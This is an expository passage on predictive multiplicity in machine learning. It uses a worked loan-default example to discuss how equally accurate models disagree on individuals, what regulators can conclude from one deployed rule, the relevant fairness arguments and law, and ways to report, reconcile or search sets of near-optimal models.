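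The evidence fits both parts of this account. In the Catalan pool, disagreement was concentrated among people whose scores were near the threshold. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found a similar pattern in models that estimate risks instead of giving yes/no answers. They counted a conflict when another good model's estimate for the same person differed from the baseline by at least 20 percentage points. In breast cancer data, every person with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% had a conflicting estimate.

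Unusual cases were also more likely to get conflicting estimates. Across seven datasets, fewer than 10% of the cases with more than 20 duplicates had conflicting estimates. Closeness to the boundary between the two outcomes also mattered, since in artificial data, outliers near it were more prone to conflict than outliers far from it.

A large share of people can fall near the decision boundary. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports high ambiguity and discrepancy among 100 sampled models on three datasets, including COMPAS, and attributes this to the competing outcomes having similar scores in most cases. In data on sleep apnea, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that 95.8% of people's estimates could change substantially under at least one good model (ambiguity), but no single good model changed more than 1.2% of them (discrepancy).

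Ambiguity can also differ sharply between ethnic groups. For violent rearrest in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. For the risk of any rearrest, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. The two studies used different outcomes and definitions of conflict, so they don't show that one group is always the most affected. In artificial data where a minority followed a different pattern from the majority, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found much higher ambiguity in the minority, which a model can fit badly without losing much overall accuracy.

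### Disagreement and ordinary uncertainty

A person's outcome can be uncertain even when all the good models make the same prediction. For example, all the lender's models predict default for an applicant with both features, but 20% of such applicants repaid.

Models can also disagree when the features completely determine the outcome. In the example with four linear classifiers, everyone in a group has the same outcome, but the classifiers disagree because no linear classifier can express the pattern. A decision tree with four leaves would get every case right.

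More data can make good models agree on a case even when its outcome is still uncertain. With the 10,000 loan records imagined earlier, only rule "A" stayed in the Rashomon set. An applicant with only a missed payment would then get the same prediction from every good model, but would still have a 45% chance of repaying.

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish multiplicity mathematically from a standard measure of uncertainty, which averages predictions over all possible models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. Multiplicity considers only models good enough to deploy. They also distinguish it from variance, which measures how much one training method's predictions change when its training data change. Multiplicity can also come from choices such as which features to use or how to penalise a model's size.

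When the disagreement comes only from noisy outcomes, Ganesh and colleagues think an ordinary measure of uncertainty is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that the two approaches can give similar results when the permitted models can express the true pattern. In general, however, even well-calibrated models, whose predicted risks match the observed frequencies, can give the same person conflicting predictions.

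Agreement between models is also not evidence that they are right about a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that a check based on agreement will miss cases where all the models make the same mistake. In the loan example, such a check would flag the 20 applicants with one feature, on whom each rule makes ten errors, but pass the 16 applicants whom every rule gets wrong.

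## What an overseer can and cannot conclude from the one model shown

Overseers usually see one model and its reported accuracy, and rarely see a Rashomon set. Suppose the lender sends its regulator only rule "A" from the loan example, "if the applicant has missed a payment, predict default", and truthfully reports that it is right 74% of the time. The report leaves out how the lender arrived at that rule instead of another.

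### How one model comes to be chosen

Rules "A" and "B" tie exactly in the loan data. A solver that replaces its current best tree only when it finds a better one will keep whichever rule it scores first, which may depend on the order of the columns in the lender's spreadsheet. Other programs break ties at random. The widely used library scikit-learn shuffles the features before it looks for each split, so a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) can change the result from "A" to "B".

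The choice can also happen earlier, when the analyst cuts a number into yes/no features. Feature B is "account under two years old". Suppose four of the defaulters, and nobody who repaid, had accounts between one and two years old. With a one-year cutoff, "B" would make 30 errors instead of 26, and "A" would be the only best tree. An analyst choosing between one year and two would have no reason to think about missed payments, yet the choice would determine whether loan decisions depend on them. Default settings matter in the same way, since "A or B" ranks below "A" only because of the leaf penalty.

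In their survey, Ganesh and colleagues sort such choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Developers make intentional choices knowing the likely effect, and conventional ones out of habit or convenience. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, have effects that nobody can predict before training. Most real choices mix these elements. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call a choice arbitrary if someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing there was a choice, and random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) adds that ordinary projects routinely produce many good models without developers thinking of them as a Rashomon set.

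The explanation shows none of this history, because it is only the finished rule, which reads the same however the lender arrived at it. In the 10,000-record version of the example, "A" was the only tree in the Rashomon set and was right 75% of the time. A regulator who reads the same rule with an accuracy of 74% or 75% cannot tell whether the Rashomon set contained five other trees or none.

The regulator might still draw any of five conclusions from the rule. Only one of them, that the system applies this rule, survives.

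### That the system applies this rule

The regulator can check whether the rule matches the lender's decisions by running it on past applications. A separate explanation of a black box offers no such assurance. The regulator still has to confirm that the lender uses the rule it submitted, that staff do not override it, and that "missed a payment" means the same thing in every branch.

Zhang and Chu (2026) show in *Same Model, Different People* that a trained model can make different decisions on the same inputs when only the computer arithmetic changes. For a small language model that made 204,204 yes/no decisions, coarser rounding changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and only some of the affected people were the same. Such changes happen when a score is very close to the cutoff. A rule based on whether someone missed a payment has no score to round, so the problem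 hardly affects small rule models.

### That these factors drive the outcome in the world

Rule "A" works because missed payments and defaults tend to occur together in the lender's records, but an overseer can't tell from the rule whether missed payments cause defaults. Some people may miss payments because they have lost their jobs, and later default for the same reason. If so, payment reminders would improve customers' records without preventing many defaults.

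An overseer cannot even conclude from the one model shown that missed payments are the best available warning sign, since "B" predicts equally well without them. Looking at each factor's importance across the whole set of good models would reveal this, but it would not show which factors are causes, because even a factor that every good model needs could be a proxy for something nobody recorded.

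### That the data required this decision

The prediction for the 20 applicants with exactly one of the two features depends on the choice of model. But the regulator cannot tell from rule "A" which refusals depend on that choice. An applicant with only a missed payment gets the same stated reason as an applicant with both features, whom every good model would refuse.

Even highly accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One classifier selects all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, but Juan's chance of an interview depends entirely on which classifier the employer bought.

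Real lending provides some evidence of this. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. They attribute much of the difference to predictive multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus hold similar information, predict the same thing and are about equally accurate. If the bureaus' files differ, the 29% figure overstates the effect of the choice of model.

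### That the disputed factor was needed for accuracy

Suppose the lender uses "B" instead, and campaigners object that account age counts against recent immigrants. The lender answers that account age is essential, because shuffling it raises the error rate from 26% to 50%. That result shows only that "B" relies on account age. It does not answer the objection, because "A" ignores account age and makes no more errors. To find out whether a factor is needed, the lender has to look for the best model without it.

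Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction problem almost always has several models that perform equally well but can affect demographic groups differently. They conclude that organisations using algorithms for housing, employment or credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones.

A lender can still be right that a feature is necessary. In the version with 10,000 records, the lender could say that dropping payment history lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and the regulator could decide whether that loss is too large. But nobody could get this figure by reading "A" alone, because it comes from comparing models.

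Removing a disputed factor may also achieve less than its critics hope. Black, Raghavan and Barocas describe debates about risk scores in criminal justice, where experts and advocates have proposed leaving out nonviolent arrests, apparently expecting this to reduce racial disparities. A model that leaves them out may make much the same predictions from other factors, in which case the disparities would remain. For the same reason, an interested party could pick the model whose reasons look best.

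### That the system will act sensibly on unfamiliar cases

Suppose the lender starts lending to students, and 900 of the first 1,000 student applicants have a young account and no missed payment. "A" accepts all 900 and "B" refuses them all. The two rules were equally accurate on the data the lender used to justify its choice. The old records contain only ten people with this combination, five of whom defaulted, so they give no reason to prefer either rule. If 20% of the 900 students would default, "A" is wrong about 180 of them and "B" about 720. If 80% would default, the figures are reversed.

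A readable rule does let the regulator predict what will happen to the students, and object. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed able to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but failed outside the hospital where its developers had trained it. It had learned to recognise scans from a portable machine, which stamped its images with the word PORTABLE. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned in an ambulance, on that machine. If the system had been a rule list with the condition "scan is stamped PORTABLE", a radiologist could have spotted the problem before anyone used it.

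### The case for checking a model line by line

Rudin and colleagues can therefore accept that four of the five conclusions fail and still defend readable models, whose value is that people can check and contest each line. They never offered such a model as a claim about causes.

In the interview with Scallan, Rudin describes how this worked on a project to maintain New York City's power grid. The data included trouble tickets that were hard to understand and cable records going back to the 1880s. Rudin first tried a black box, which produced repair suggestions that made no sense. Rudin then switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped find faults in both the models and the data. After that, the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes.

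One faithful rule also serves the purposes that Creel and Hellman give for explaining decisions to the people affected. It helps expose forbidden factors such as race. It shows applicants what they might improve, at least while the lender keeps the same rule. It also lets them correct mistakes in their records. For example, an applicant refused under "A" can produce a bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time.

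This is a strong reply, because auditors mostly look for mistakes. But a line-by-line check finds only lines that look wrong. The engineers could reject a senseless repair because they knew the grid. A loan officer would probably find "missed a payment" and "account under two years old" equally sensible, and would approve whichever rule the software happened to produce. Rudin also accepts that disagreement between good models matters. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) states that conflicting predictions undermine trust in high-stakes uses.

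### Whether people are owed a reason for the choice of rule

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that people need a justification for the choice of rule as well as an account of the rule itself. Developers used to justify a model by its accuracy, assuming that only one model could be the most accurate. If several are equally accurate, a refused applicant can ask why the lender used the one that refused them, and the lender can no longer justify that choice by accuracy alone.

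An applicant can fairly ask why the lender chose a particular model even when the other models would have made the same decision. Suppose one model refuses anyone with feature A, and another refuses only people with both A and B. Both refuse an applicant who has both features, but she could reverse the second refusal by changing either feature, and the first only by changing A. Black, Raghavan and Barocas want developers to state and defend the criteria, beyond accuracy, that they use to choose a model.

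Black, Raghavan and Barocas agree with the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody can complain of losing a job they would have had under another equally accurate model, since there was never one correct model to serve as the baseline. They do not claim that anyone has a right to a particular model, but they add that accuracy does not require anyone to receive a particular prediction either.

Creel and Hellman doubt that a decision wrongs anyone merely by being arbitrary. If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, people have an interest in being able to plan, but not usually a right to it. If it means unconstrained by any rule, the complaint does not apply to an algorithm, which always follows a rule. The most plausible remaining meaning is that the lender's method serves the lender's aims badly. But then the applicant is claiming that the lender has a duty to pursue profit efficiently, and Creel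 and Hellman see no reason to think it owes applicants this.

The complaint is even weaker when the models are equally good, because a lender who uses any of them is pursuing its aims as well as it can. Creel and Hellman point out only that the lender has no self-interested reason to prefer the model it uses to the others.

They make exceptions for special circumstances. An employer that has announced its criteria may wrong applicants by using different ones, because it has broken a promise or because people relied on the announcement. In criminal justice, the stakes create a duty to be accurate. Discrimination by race or sex is wrong whether or not it is arbitrary.

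Creel and Hellman's main concern is scale. If one lender uses "A" and another uses "B", someone with a missed payment and an old account can get a loan from the second. If every lender uses "A", that person cannot borrow anywhere, although half of such people in the records repaid. Creel and Hellman hold that excluding someone from a large part of an important field, such as credit or employment, needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and helping a company make money may not be a sufficient one. They note that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same automated system to screen job candidates. Competing systems can also exclude the same people if their developers trained them on the same few datasets.

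Black, Raghavan and Barocas answer that US credit laws seem designed to protect people from arbitrary treatment by a private lender whether or not they could borrow elsewhere. That is evidence of what legislators wanted, but it does not show that Creel and Hellman are wrong about what lenders morally owe people.

Other researchers stress the harm to individuals. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that job-seekers whose results vary from model to model cannot learn from experience which applications deserve more effort, so they are at a disadvantage to people with stable results. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a medical decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models.

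For an overseer, the two sides' conclusions differ less than their arguments. Both give a court reason to question how a developer chose a re-offending score, and a regulator reason to question a score that a whole industry shares. They disagree about an ordinary lender with plenty of competitors. Creel and Hellman would let such a lender use any rule that does not discriminate or break a promise, while Black, Raghavan and Barocas would still ask it to defend its choice.

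### How people react when they learn of the alternatives

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 adults in the United States, as people whom such systems might affect. They chose eight tasks, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades, with the help of a preliminary study of 199 people. Each participant learned what multiplicity is, read about an AI system for one task, and answered four questions about its fairness on a seven-point scale. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first on some cases, and answered the questions again.

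The overall fairness ratings did not change significantly. Taken separately, ratings of the system's decisions fell by an average of 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but both changes were very small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

This is only weak evidence that people do not mind an arbitrary choice of model. The scenarios were hypothetical, and no participant learned that a decision about them personally depended on which model the organisation used. Meyer and colleagues expect that people who knew this would give lower fairness ratings. Participants also saw no explanations of how the models reached their decisions, so they never had to compare conflicting reasons for the same outcome.

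Participants had much stronger views about what should happen when the models disagree. When given two options, they chose a human expert about 80% of the time when one was offered, and a random choice only 28% of the time. They also disliked the usual practice of simply using the original model. For tumour detection, preventive care and job probation, they showed no significant preference for options that cost nothing over those with a small extra cost.

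The dislike of random choice conflicts with Creel and Hellman's proposal to draw at random from several good models so that the same people do not always lose. The preference for a human expert is hard to satisfy when models disagree on many cases. On COMPAS, near-optimal trees disagree about roughly half of the people, so sending every disputed case to an expert would leave the system deciding only the other half.

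### What the law requires a lender to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send people they refuse a notice giving the principal reasons. A lender who uses "A" can write "missed payment" and comply. Black, Raghavan and Barocas explain that these laws ordinarily require lenders to explain the particular decision, but not to justify how they make decisions. The notice may still put some indirect pressure on lenders, because an applicant can challenge a reason that seems unrelated to repayment. "Missed payment" and "account too new" both sound reasonable, so neither would prompt such a challenge.

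Black, Raghavan and Barocas wrote in 2022 that the law required a lender to justify its method only if someone showed that the method had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The lender could usually justify the method by showing that its model predicted default reasonably well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has since moved to end disparate-impact claims under that Act, starting with a proposal in November 2025.

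Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues make a different argument, based on Canadian law. If a hiring system's results are more arbitrary for a protected group than for others, they contend, this could itself count as an adverse impact, and so as discrimination. They see a gap in the law's coverage of other harms from arbitrariness.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its main duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so they would probably apply to the lender's rule. Article 13 requires the company that develops a system to tell the organisation that uses it, called the deployer, about the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limitations, interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. Under Article 86, someone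 seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in such products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

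These articles do not expressly mention equally good alternatives. The lender could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling the applicant that the system predicted default because of a missed payment and that staff refused the loan on that basis.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act nevertheless requires providers to report how reliable a system is for particular individuals. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the European Commission has told the bodies drafting technical standards that accuracy here means the system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of correct predictions. Annex IV requires technical documentation to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to include similar information "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if good models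 split evenly over what to predict for a person, models of that kind cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall. On this reading, a provider who reported only that the lender's rule is right 74% of the time would omit important information about the 20 applicants with exactly one of the two features.

They present a measure of disagreement as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that the Act does not say which individuals a provider must assess. The provider may also be unable to know whom a deployer will use the system on. They therefore suggest giving deployers a tool to check each case, though they recognise that this goes beyond deployers' current obligations.

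The wording of the Act supports Frohnapfel and colleagues' argument less than their quotations suggest. Both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but the quotations leave out the last four words. A provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Courts have not had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply. Disagreement between models is also an imperfect measure of accuracy for an individual, since good models can all be wrong about the same person.

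## Showing overseers the whole set instead of one model

The lender could report on all its near-optimal trees to show its regulator which refusals depend on the choice of rule "A". Real sets are too large to read tree by tree, so a useful report has to summarise them.

### What such a report can contain

The lender can state a point without qualification when all the good models agree on it. When they differ, it can give the lowest and highest values and flag the applicants whose decision depends on which model is used. The table compares a report on rule "A" with a report on all four rules that the lender's six trees express.

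| | Rule "A" only | All good rules |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 26% | 26% |
| Applicants refused | 50 | 40 to 60 |
| Refused applicants who repaid | 13 | 8 to 18 |
| Accepted applicants who defaulted | 13 | 8 to 18 |
| Reliance on missed payments | 1.92 | 1.00 to 1.92 |
| Decisions that depend on the rule | not reported | 20 |
| What would reverse a refusal of someone with both problems | a clean payment record | a clean payment record and an older account |

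Every good rule rejects the 40 applicants with both a missed payment and a young account, and accepts the 40 with neither. Every good rule also uses at least one of these two features, and none counts either one in an applicant's favour. The regulator can rely on these statements whichever good rule the lender deploys.

The ranges need careful reading, because the best values in them may come from different rules. "A and B" refuses only 8 people who would have repaid, but accepts 18 who default. With "A or B", those numbers are 18 and 8, and no rule gets both down to 8. The rules share an error rate of 26%, so that figure doesn't show that picking one means choosing whether the lender or the applicants should bear more of the mistakes.

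A claim about every good model also requires a complete list of those models, and the report has to include the rule in use. The range for missed payments starts at 1.00 because rule "B" ignores them, but that doesn't help an applicant whom the lender refused under rule "A".

### How much the set changes when the data change

Suppose the lender discovers that one of the five applicants who had only a missed payment and were recorded as repaying had in fact defaulted. Rules "A" and "B" tied before the correction, but now "A" makes 25 errors and scores 0.27, while "B" makes 27 and scores 0.29. A lender that had happened to pick "B" would now find "A" ranked first, with a different reason for refusing people.

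The set as a whole is steadier. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Ethan Hsu, Harry Chen and colleagues, proves this for two datasets that each contain n cases and differ in at most K of them. Every model in one dataset's Rashomon set is also in the other's, provided the additive tolerance grows by

2K ÷ n

Changing K cases can move any model's error rate by at most K/n. At worst, one model's objective rises by K/n while the best objective falls by K/n, so the gap between them grows by 2K/n.

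If 100 cases out of 10,000 change, the extra tolerance is 0.02. If one of the lender's 100 records changes, the extra tolerance is also 0.02, which equals the gap that opened between "A" and "B". The lender's original threshold allowed an increase of only 0.014, so "B" drops out of the set. If the lender allows 0.034, all six trees stay in.

The theorem also lets the lender test its general statements in advance by checking them on a wider set than the one it reports. Any tree that accepts applicants with both problems, or refuses those with neither, scores at least 0.51 on the original records, 0.23 above the best tree's score. So with an additive tolerance of 0.014, the statement about those 80 applicants would still hold if any ten of the 100 records changed.

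Hsu and colleagues tested the theorem on four datasets, using trees of depth at most 5 and an additive tolerance of 0.03. They removed up to 6% of the cases from one cluster of similar cases, replaced them with copies of cases from another cluster, and reversed each copy's outcome with probability one half. When they widened the tolerance as the theorem requires, every original tree stayed in the set. They report in the main text that more than 80% of the models remained after a 6% change, and nearly all after a 2% change. These figures must refer to the original tolerance, since the theorem guarantees that all the models remain under the widened one. The figures are also more useful than the result for the widened tolerance, because a 6% change would widen it to 0.15, which is too loose to call the models equally good.

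The 80% counts the old trees that remained in the set but not the new ones added to it. A single new tree can make a claim about every good model false, so an auditor who relies on such a claim should check it on the wider set.

Larger changes to the data can make the guarantee too loose to be useful. The resampling that Donnelly and colleagues used replaces about 37% of the cases with repeats, so the theorem would require an extra tolerance of about 0.74. A second theorem by Hsu and colleagues covers changes in the mix of cases when the link between features and outcomes stays the same, but it allows only tiny changes. For example, it guarantees that models within 0.02 of the best stay within 0.04 if a group that made up half of the applicants grows to about 51%.

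### Putting the disputed cases to a vote

After flagging the 20 disputed applicants, the lender still has to decide about them. A vote among its six good trees would split three to three on every one of these applicants, so the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. Refusing on a tie gives the same decisions as "A or B", and accepting on a tie gives the same decisions as "A and B". The lender would still be making an arbitrary choice, but in a tie-breaking rule that fewer people will examine.

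Exact ties are less likely when a large set of models votes, but duplicate trees count as extra votes unless the analyst removes them. A vote also keeps any mistake that all the models share, so it would still misclassify the 16 applicants whom all the lender's rules get wrong.

The main drawback is that nobody can follow a majority vote of 100,000 trees, even though a clerk could follow any one of them. An applicant could learn how many trees voted against them and still not know what to change.

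A vote among a small sample of models is easier to inspect but less consistent. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small samples from the same Rashomon set can produce different decisions on cases near the boundary.

### Sending the disputed cases to a person

Referring a case to an expert avoids an arbitrary automatic decision but takes up the expert's time. Banerjee and colleagues measure this trade-off using audit risk, which arises when the model is wrong and nobody checks the case, and audit cost, which arises when an expert checks a prediction that was right.

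Their method averages the outputs of a small group of models drawn from the Rashomon set. It gives each case a consistency score, based on how far the average is from a tie and how much each model's output moves when the input changes slightly, and sends low-scoring cases to an expert. They prove that a case that would score highly under the average of the whole set will probably score highly with a small group too, and that this probability rises quickly with the number of models in the group.

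They tested the method on language models, including some they had adapted to classify rows of tabular data. Compared with auditing a single model, using a group substantially reduced the number of errors that nobody checked and moderately increased referrals. Fairly small groups came close to the auditing behaviour of the full set, though they typically missed more errors and made fewer unnecessary referrals than the full set would have.

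None of these were rule models, but the loan example shows why comparing several models can help with rules too. Rule "A" has two leaves. In one, 74% of applicants defaulted, and in the other, 74% repaid. Its predictions all have the same confidence, so any cutoff based on confidence would refer either all applicants or none. Comparing it with the other good rules identifies the 20 applicants for whom the records are evenly split between default and repayment.

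Referring those 20 applicants would lower the error rate of rule "A" from 26% to 16% if the expert judged all of them correctly, as Banerjee and colleagues assume reviewers do. That assumption is generous here because half of these applicants defaulted, and unless the expert learns something missing from the records, such as whether the applicant has a job, the expert's decisions may be no better than a coin toss.

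### Editing the models until they agree

Haghighat and colleagues instead change the models' predictions to reduce the disagreement. They propose three methods, which analysts can combine.

**Outlier correction** finds cases whose recorded outcome contradicts a confident average prediction. It reverses those outcomes in the training data, and the analyst can then retrain the models. In the validation data, set aside to check the models, it replaces such outcomes with the average prediction.

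For each new case, **local patching** finds similar cases in the validation data. If a model's errors on those cases mostly go in one direction, the method shifts that model's prediction for the new case to compensate. It cancels the shift if it would make the model do worse on the similar cases.

**Pairwise reconciliation** finds the two models that disagree most and collects the validation cases on which one gives a clearly higher risk than the other. It then moves the predictions of the model that does worse on those cases partly towards the real outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models. The method repeats this with other pairs, and applies each correction to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.

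In experiments on several datasets, pairwise reconciliation often brought ambiguity, discrepancy and other measures of disagreement close to zero. Outlier correction did not reliably reduce disagreement by itself, but it gave the other methods cleaner data. Combining all three reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. The experiments used models from several learning algorithms, so they do not show how well the methods would work on a full set of near-optimal trees.

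Reconciliation would help little with the lender's disputed applicants. On the ten people with only a missed payment, "A" and "B" are each wrong five times, so there is no worse rule to correct. If the rules gave probabilities, both could agree on a 50% chance of default, but the lender would still have to decide whether to lend to these applicants.

Outlier correction could also mislead an overseer. All of the lender's rules get the same 16 outcomes wrong, and with yes/no predictions, the method would treat those outcomes as errors in the data. Reversing them would cut each rule's recorded errors from 26 to 10, but the rules would be no better at predicting real outcomes. An auditor should therefore insist on accuracy figures from data without these corrections.

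Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. This would restore a readable rule, now based on evidence from many models. But several small trees may imitate those predictions about equally well, and the analyst would then have to choose again between different reasons for a prediction.

### Tools for browsing the set

Researchers have also built programs that let people explore a Rashomon set. TimberTrek arranges decision trees in a chart of nested rings so users can compare which features the trees test at each depth. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a web tool for comparing trees by performance. It plots each tree as a dot, with one measure on each axis and a third shown by colour. One example compares 152 near-optimal trees. The tool can also turn the plot into a heatmap by estimating values between the dots. This makes broad patterns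 easier to see, but the heatmap may show combinations of values that no actual model has.

Jin designed VAR after interviewing developers at one university, who wanted to compare near-optimal models on measures that training did not optimise, such as accuracy for people with missing data. Jin supports the tool with case studies and a user evaluation. However, VAR is meant for developers choosing a model, and success with them would not show that a judge or regulator could use it to question a model.

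*Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) describes a dashboard for decision-makers. It shows the range of predictions that different modelling choices produce for the same individual, and fits a small tree to show which choices cause the variation. Users can also compare people with different demographic profiles. A case study on predicting re-offending illustrates how the display can expose arbitrary choices, but it doesn't test whether the display improves decisions.

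*Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of showing people alternative ways to analyse data, warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm users and hide real effects. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, give an example from a reanalysis of the claim that hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier. The reanalysis combined seven choices, such as which outliers to drop, into 1,728 analyses. A standard chart of all of them is almost unreadable, and the researchers who did the reanalysis plotted only 250.

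A simpler chart, which shows only how often each result occurs, creates what researchers call an "illusion of probability". The most common result looks like the most likely one, although it may be common only because many similar analyses produce it. It is easy to make the same mistake with Rashomon sets. If 70% of the trees in a larger set predicted that a person would default, that would not mean the person had a 70% chance of defaulting.

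### What publication reveals about the training data

A small tree alone reveals little about the people in its training data. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information it can carry about them grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. Several trees together can reveal more. If the lender publishes "A" and "A and B" with their error counts, anyone can compare them. The two rules differ only on people with just a missed payment. Since the rules make the same number of errors, exactly half of that group must have defaulted. If the group had contained one person, the comparison would have revealed whether that person repaid.

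Using samples of 100 cases from each of six datasets, Hsu and colleagues measured how accurately an attacker could reconstruct the training data from up to 200 near-optimal trees. The reconstructions were more accurate when the attacker had more trees, and when the trees differed widely in their predictions rather than all being close to the best tree. This creates a problem for transparency, because an overseer also learns the most from a varied selection. Because the samples were so small, the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for a lender with a million customers.

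Hsu and colleagues distinguish this from the risk of revealing whether a particular person was in the data. Adding or removing one person barely changes the Rashomon set of a large dataset, so they expect publishing the set to reveal little about whether any one person was included. This is not a formal privacy guarantee, because a single record can still move a tree into or out of the set.

They recommend that organisations keep a varied set of models internally and publish only a few representative ones. The lender could give an auditor confidential access to the full set and publish the deployed rule with a short summary. The summary should leave out figures for very small groups, or readers could make comparisons like the one above.

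### Whether showing many models evades responsibility

In *Multiverse Analysis, Abdication of Responsibility and Manufacturing of Doubt*, Modrák (2026) objects to a similar practice in science. In a multiverse analysis, researchers test one hypothesis with every combination of data-cleaning and statistical choices they consider justifiable. The title refers to two dangers: a researcher who publishes a thousand results may avoid defending any of them, and readers who see widely scattered results may conclude that nobody knows anything.

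According to Linde and colleagues, Modrák reviewed published multiverse analyses and found that in about a quarter, researchers treated the spread of results as meaningful with little regard for the choices behind each result. Linde and colleagues also describe a dispute over a 2025 study in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion analyses and concluded that findings in political science are fragile. Auspurg replied that many of those analyses were poorly justified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method. The results became more stable once most of the unjustified analyses were removed.

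A Rashomon set is partly protected against this kind of padding, because a model must predict nearly as well as the best one to be included. But an analyst can weaken that protection by choosing a loose tolerance, such as the additive 0.05 that Frohnapfel and colleagues used for COMPAS. A model can also be accurate without its rules making sense, as with the pneumonia model that relied on the word PORTABLE.

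*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses that fit causal assumptions "someone is prepared to defend". It re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses this way. One finding still looked fragile, one no longer did, and the third's instability came from analyses that the assumptions did not support. A lender could similarly remove any rule it would refuse to deploy before reporting how much the remaining good rules disagree. It should also list what it removed and why, because otherwise it could use this step to hide inconvenient alternatives.

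The charge of manufacturing doubt applies most clearly when an organisation uses the set to defend itself. Suppose critics accuse the lender of relying on account age, and it answers that some equally good models ignore account age. If the lender uses "B", that answer is true but irrelevant to the applicants it refused. It even strengthens the critics' case, because it shows that the lender could have avoided using account age without losing accuracy.

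The charge of evading responsibility applies more fully here. Computing alternatives now takes so little effort that supplying them is almost no evidence that anyone considered them carefully. Jessica Hullman (2026) makes a similar point about science in *What a multiverse good for anyway?* Hullman notes that an AI agent can already build a multiverse from a published paper, and asks how much readers would learn if this became routine. Linde and colleagues also cite the criticism that interactive displays shift the work of interpretation from analysts to readers. A lender that gave its regulator a million trees and a browsing tool would be shifting that work to the regulator. The lender also has to accept or refuse each applicant, while a scientist can leave a question open.

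*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) proposes using a multiverse to identify which defensible choices change the conclusion, rather than to judge whether a study is trustworthy. This suits the lender, whose four rules differ only in their answers to two questions: whether to refuse people whose only problem is a missed payment, and whether to refuse people whose only problem is a young account. The lender can put both questions in its report, with its answers and reasons, and the regulator can then challenge those reasons without reading the trees.

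## Searching the set for fairer, more robust or more private models

The lender's four rules make the same number of mistakes, so the lender can choose between them on other grounds. A secondary criterion is any property wanted in a model besides accuracy, such as similar treatment of two groups, resistance to false inputs or privacy for the people in the training data. The search computes the Rashomon set once, scores every model in it on that criterion, and keeps the model with the best score.

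Suppose 40 of the lender's 100 applicants are recent immigrants, who more often have young accounts.

| Applicants with | Recent immigrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 16 | 24 |
| only A | 1 | 9 |
| only B | 9 | 1 |
| neither | 14 | 26 |

The lender wants to refuse both groups at similar rates, a criterion known as statistical parity.

| Rule | Objective | Recent immigrants refused | Others refused | Gap (percentage points) |
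|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 42.5% | 55.0% | −12.5 |
| B | 0.28 | 62.5% | 41.7% | +20.8 |
| A and B | 0.29 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| A or B | 0.29 | 65.0% | 56.7% | +8.3 |

A solver that returns only the best tree will return "A" or "B", and both leave a large gap. A search of the set finds "A and B", which closes the gap with one extra leaf and still makes 26 errors. Using "A and B" may still cost the lender money, because it accepts more people who default.

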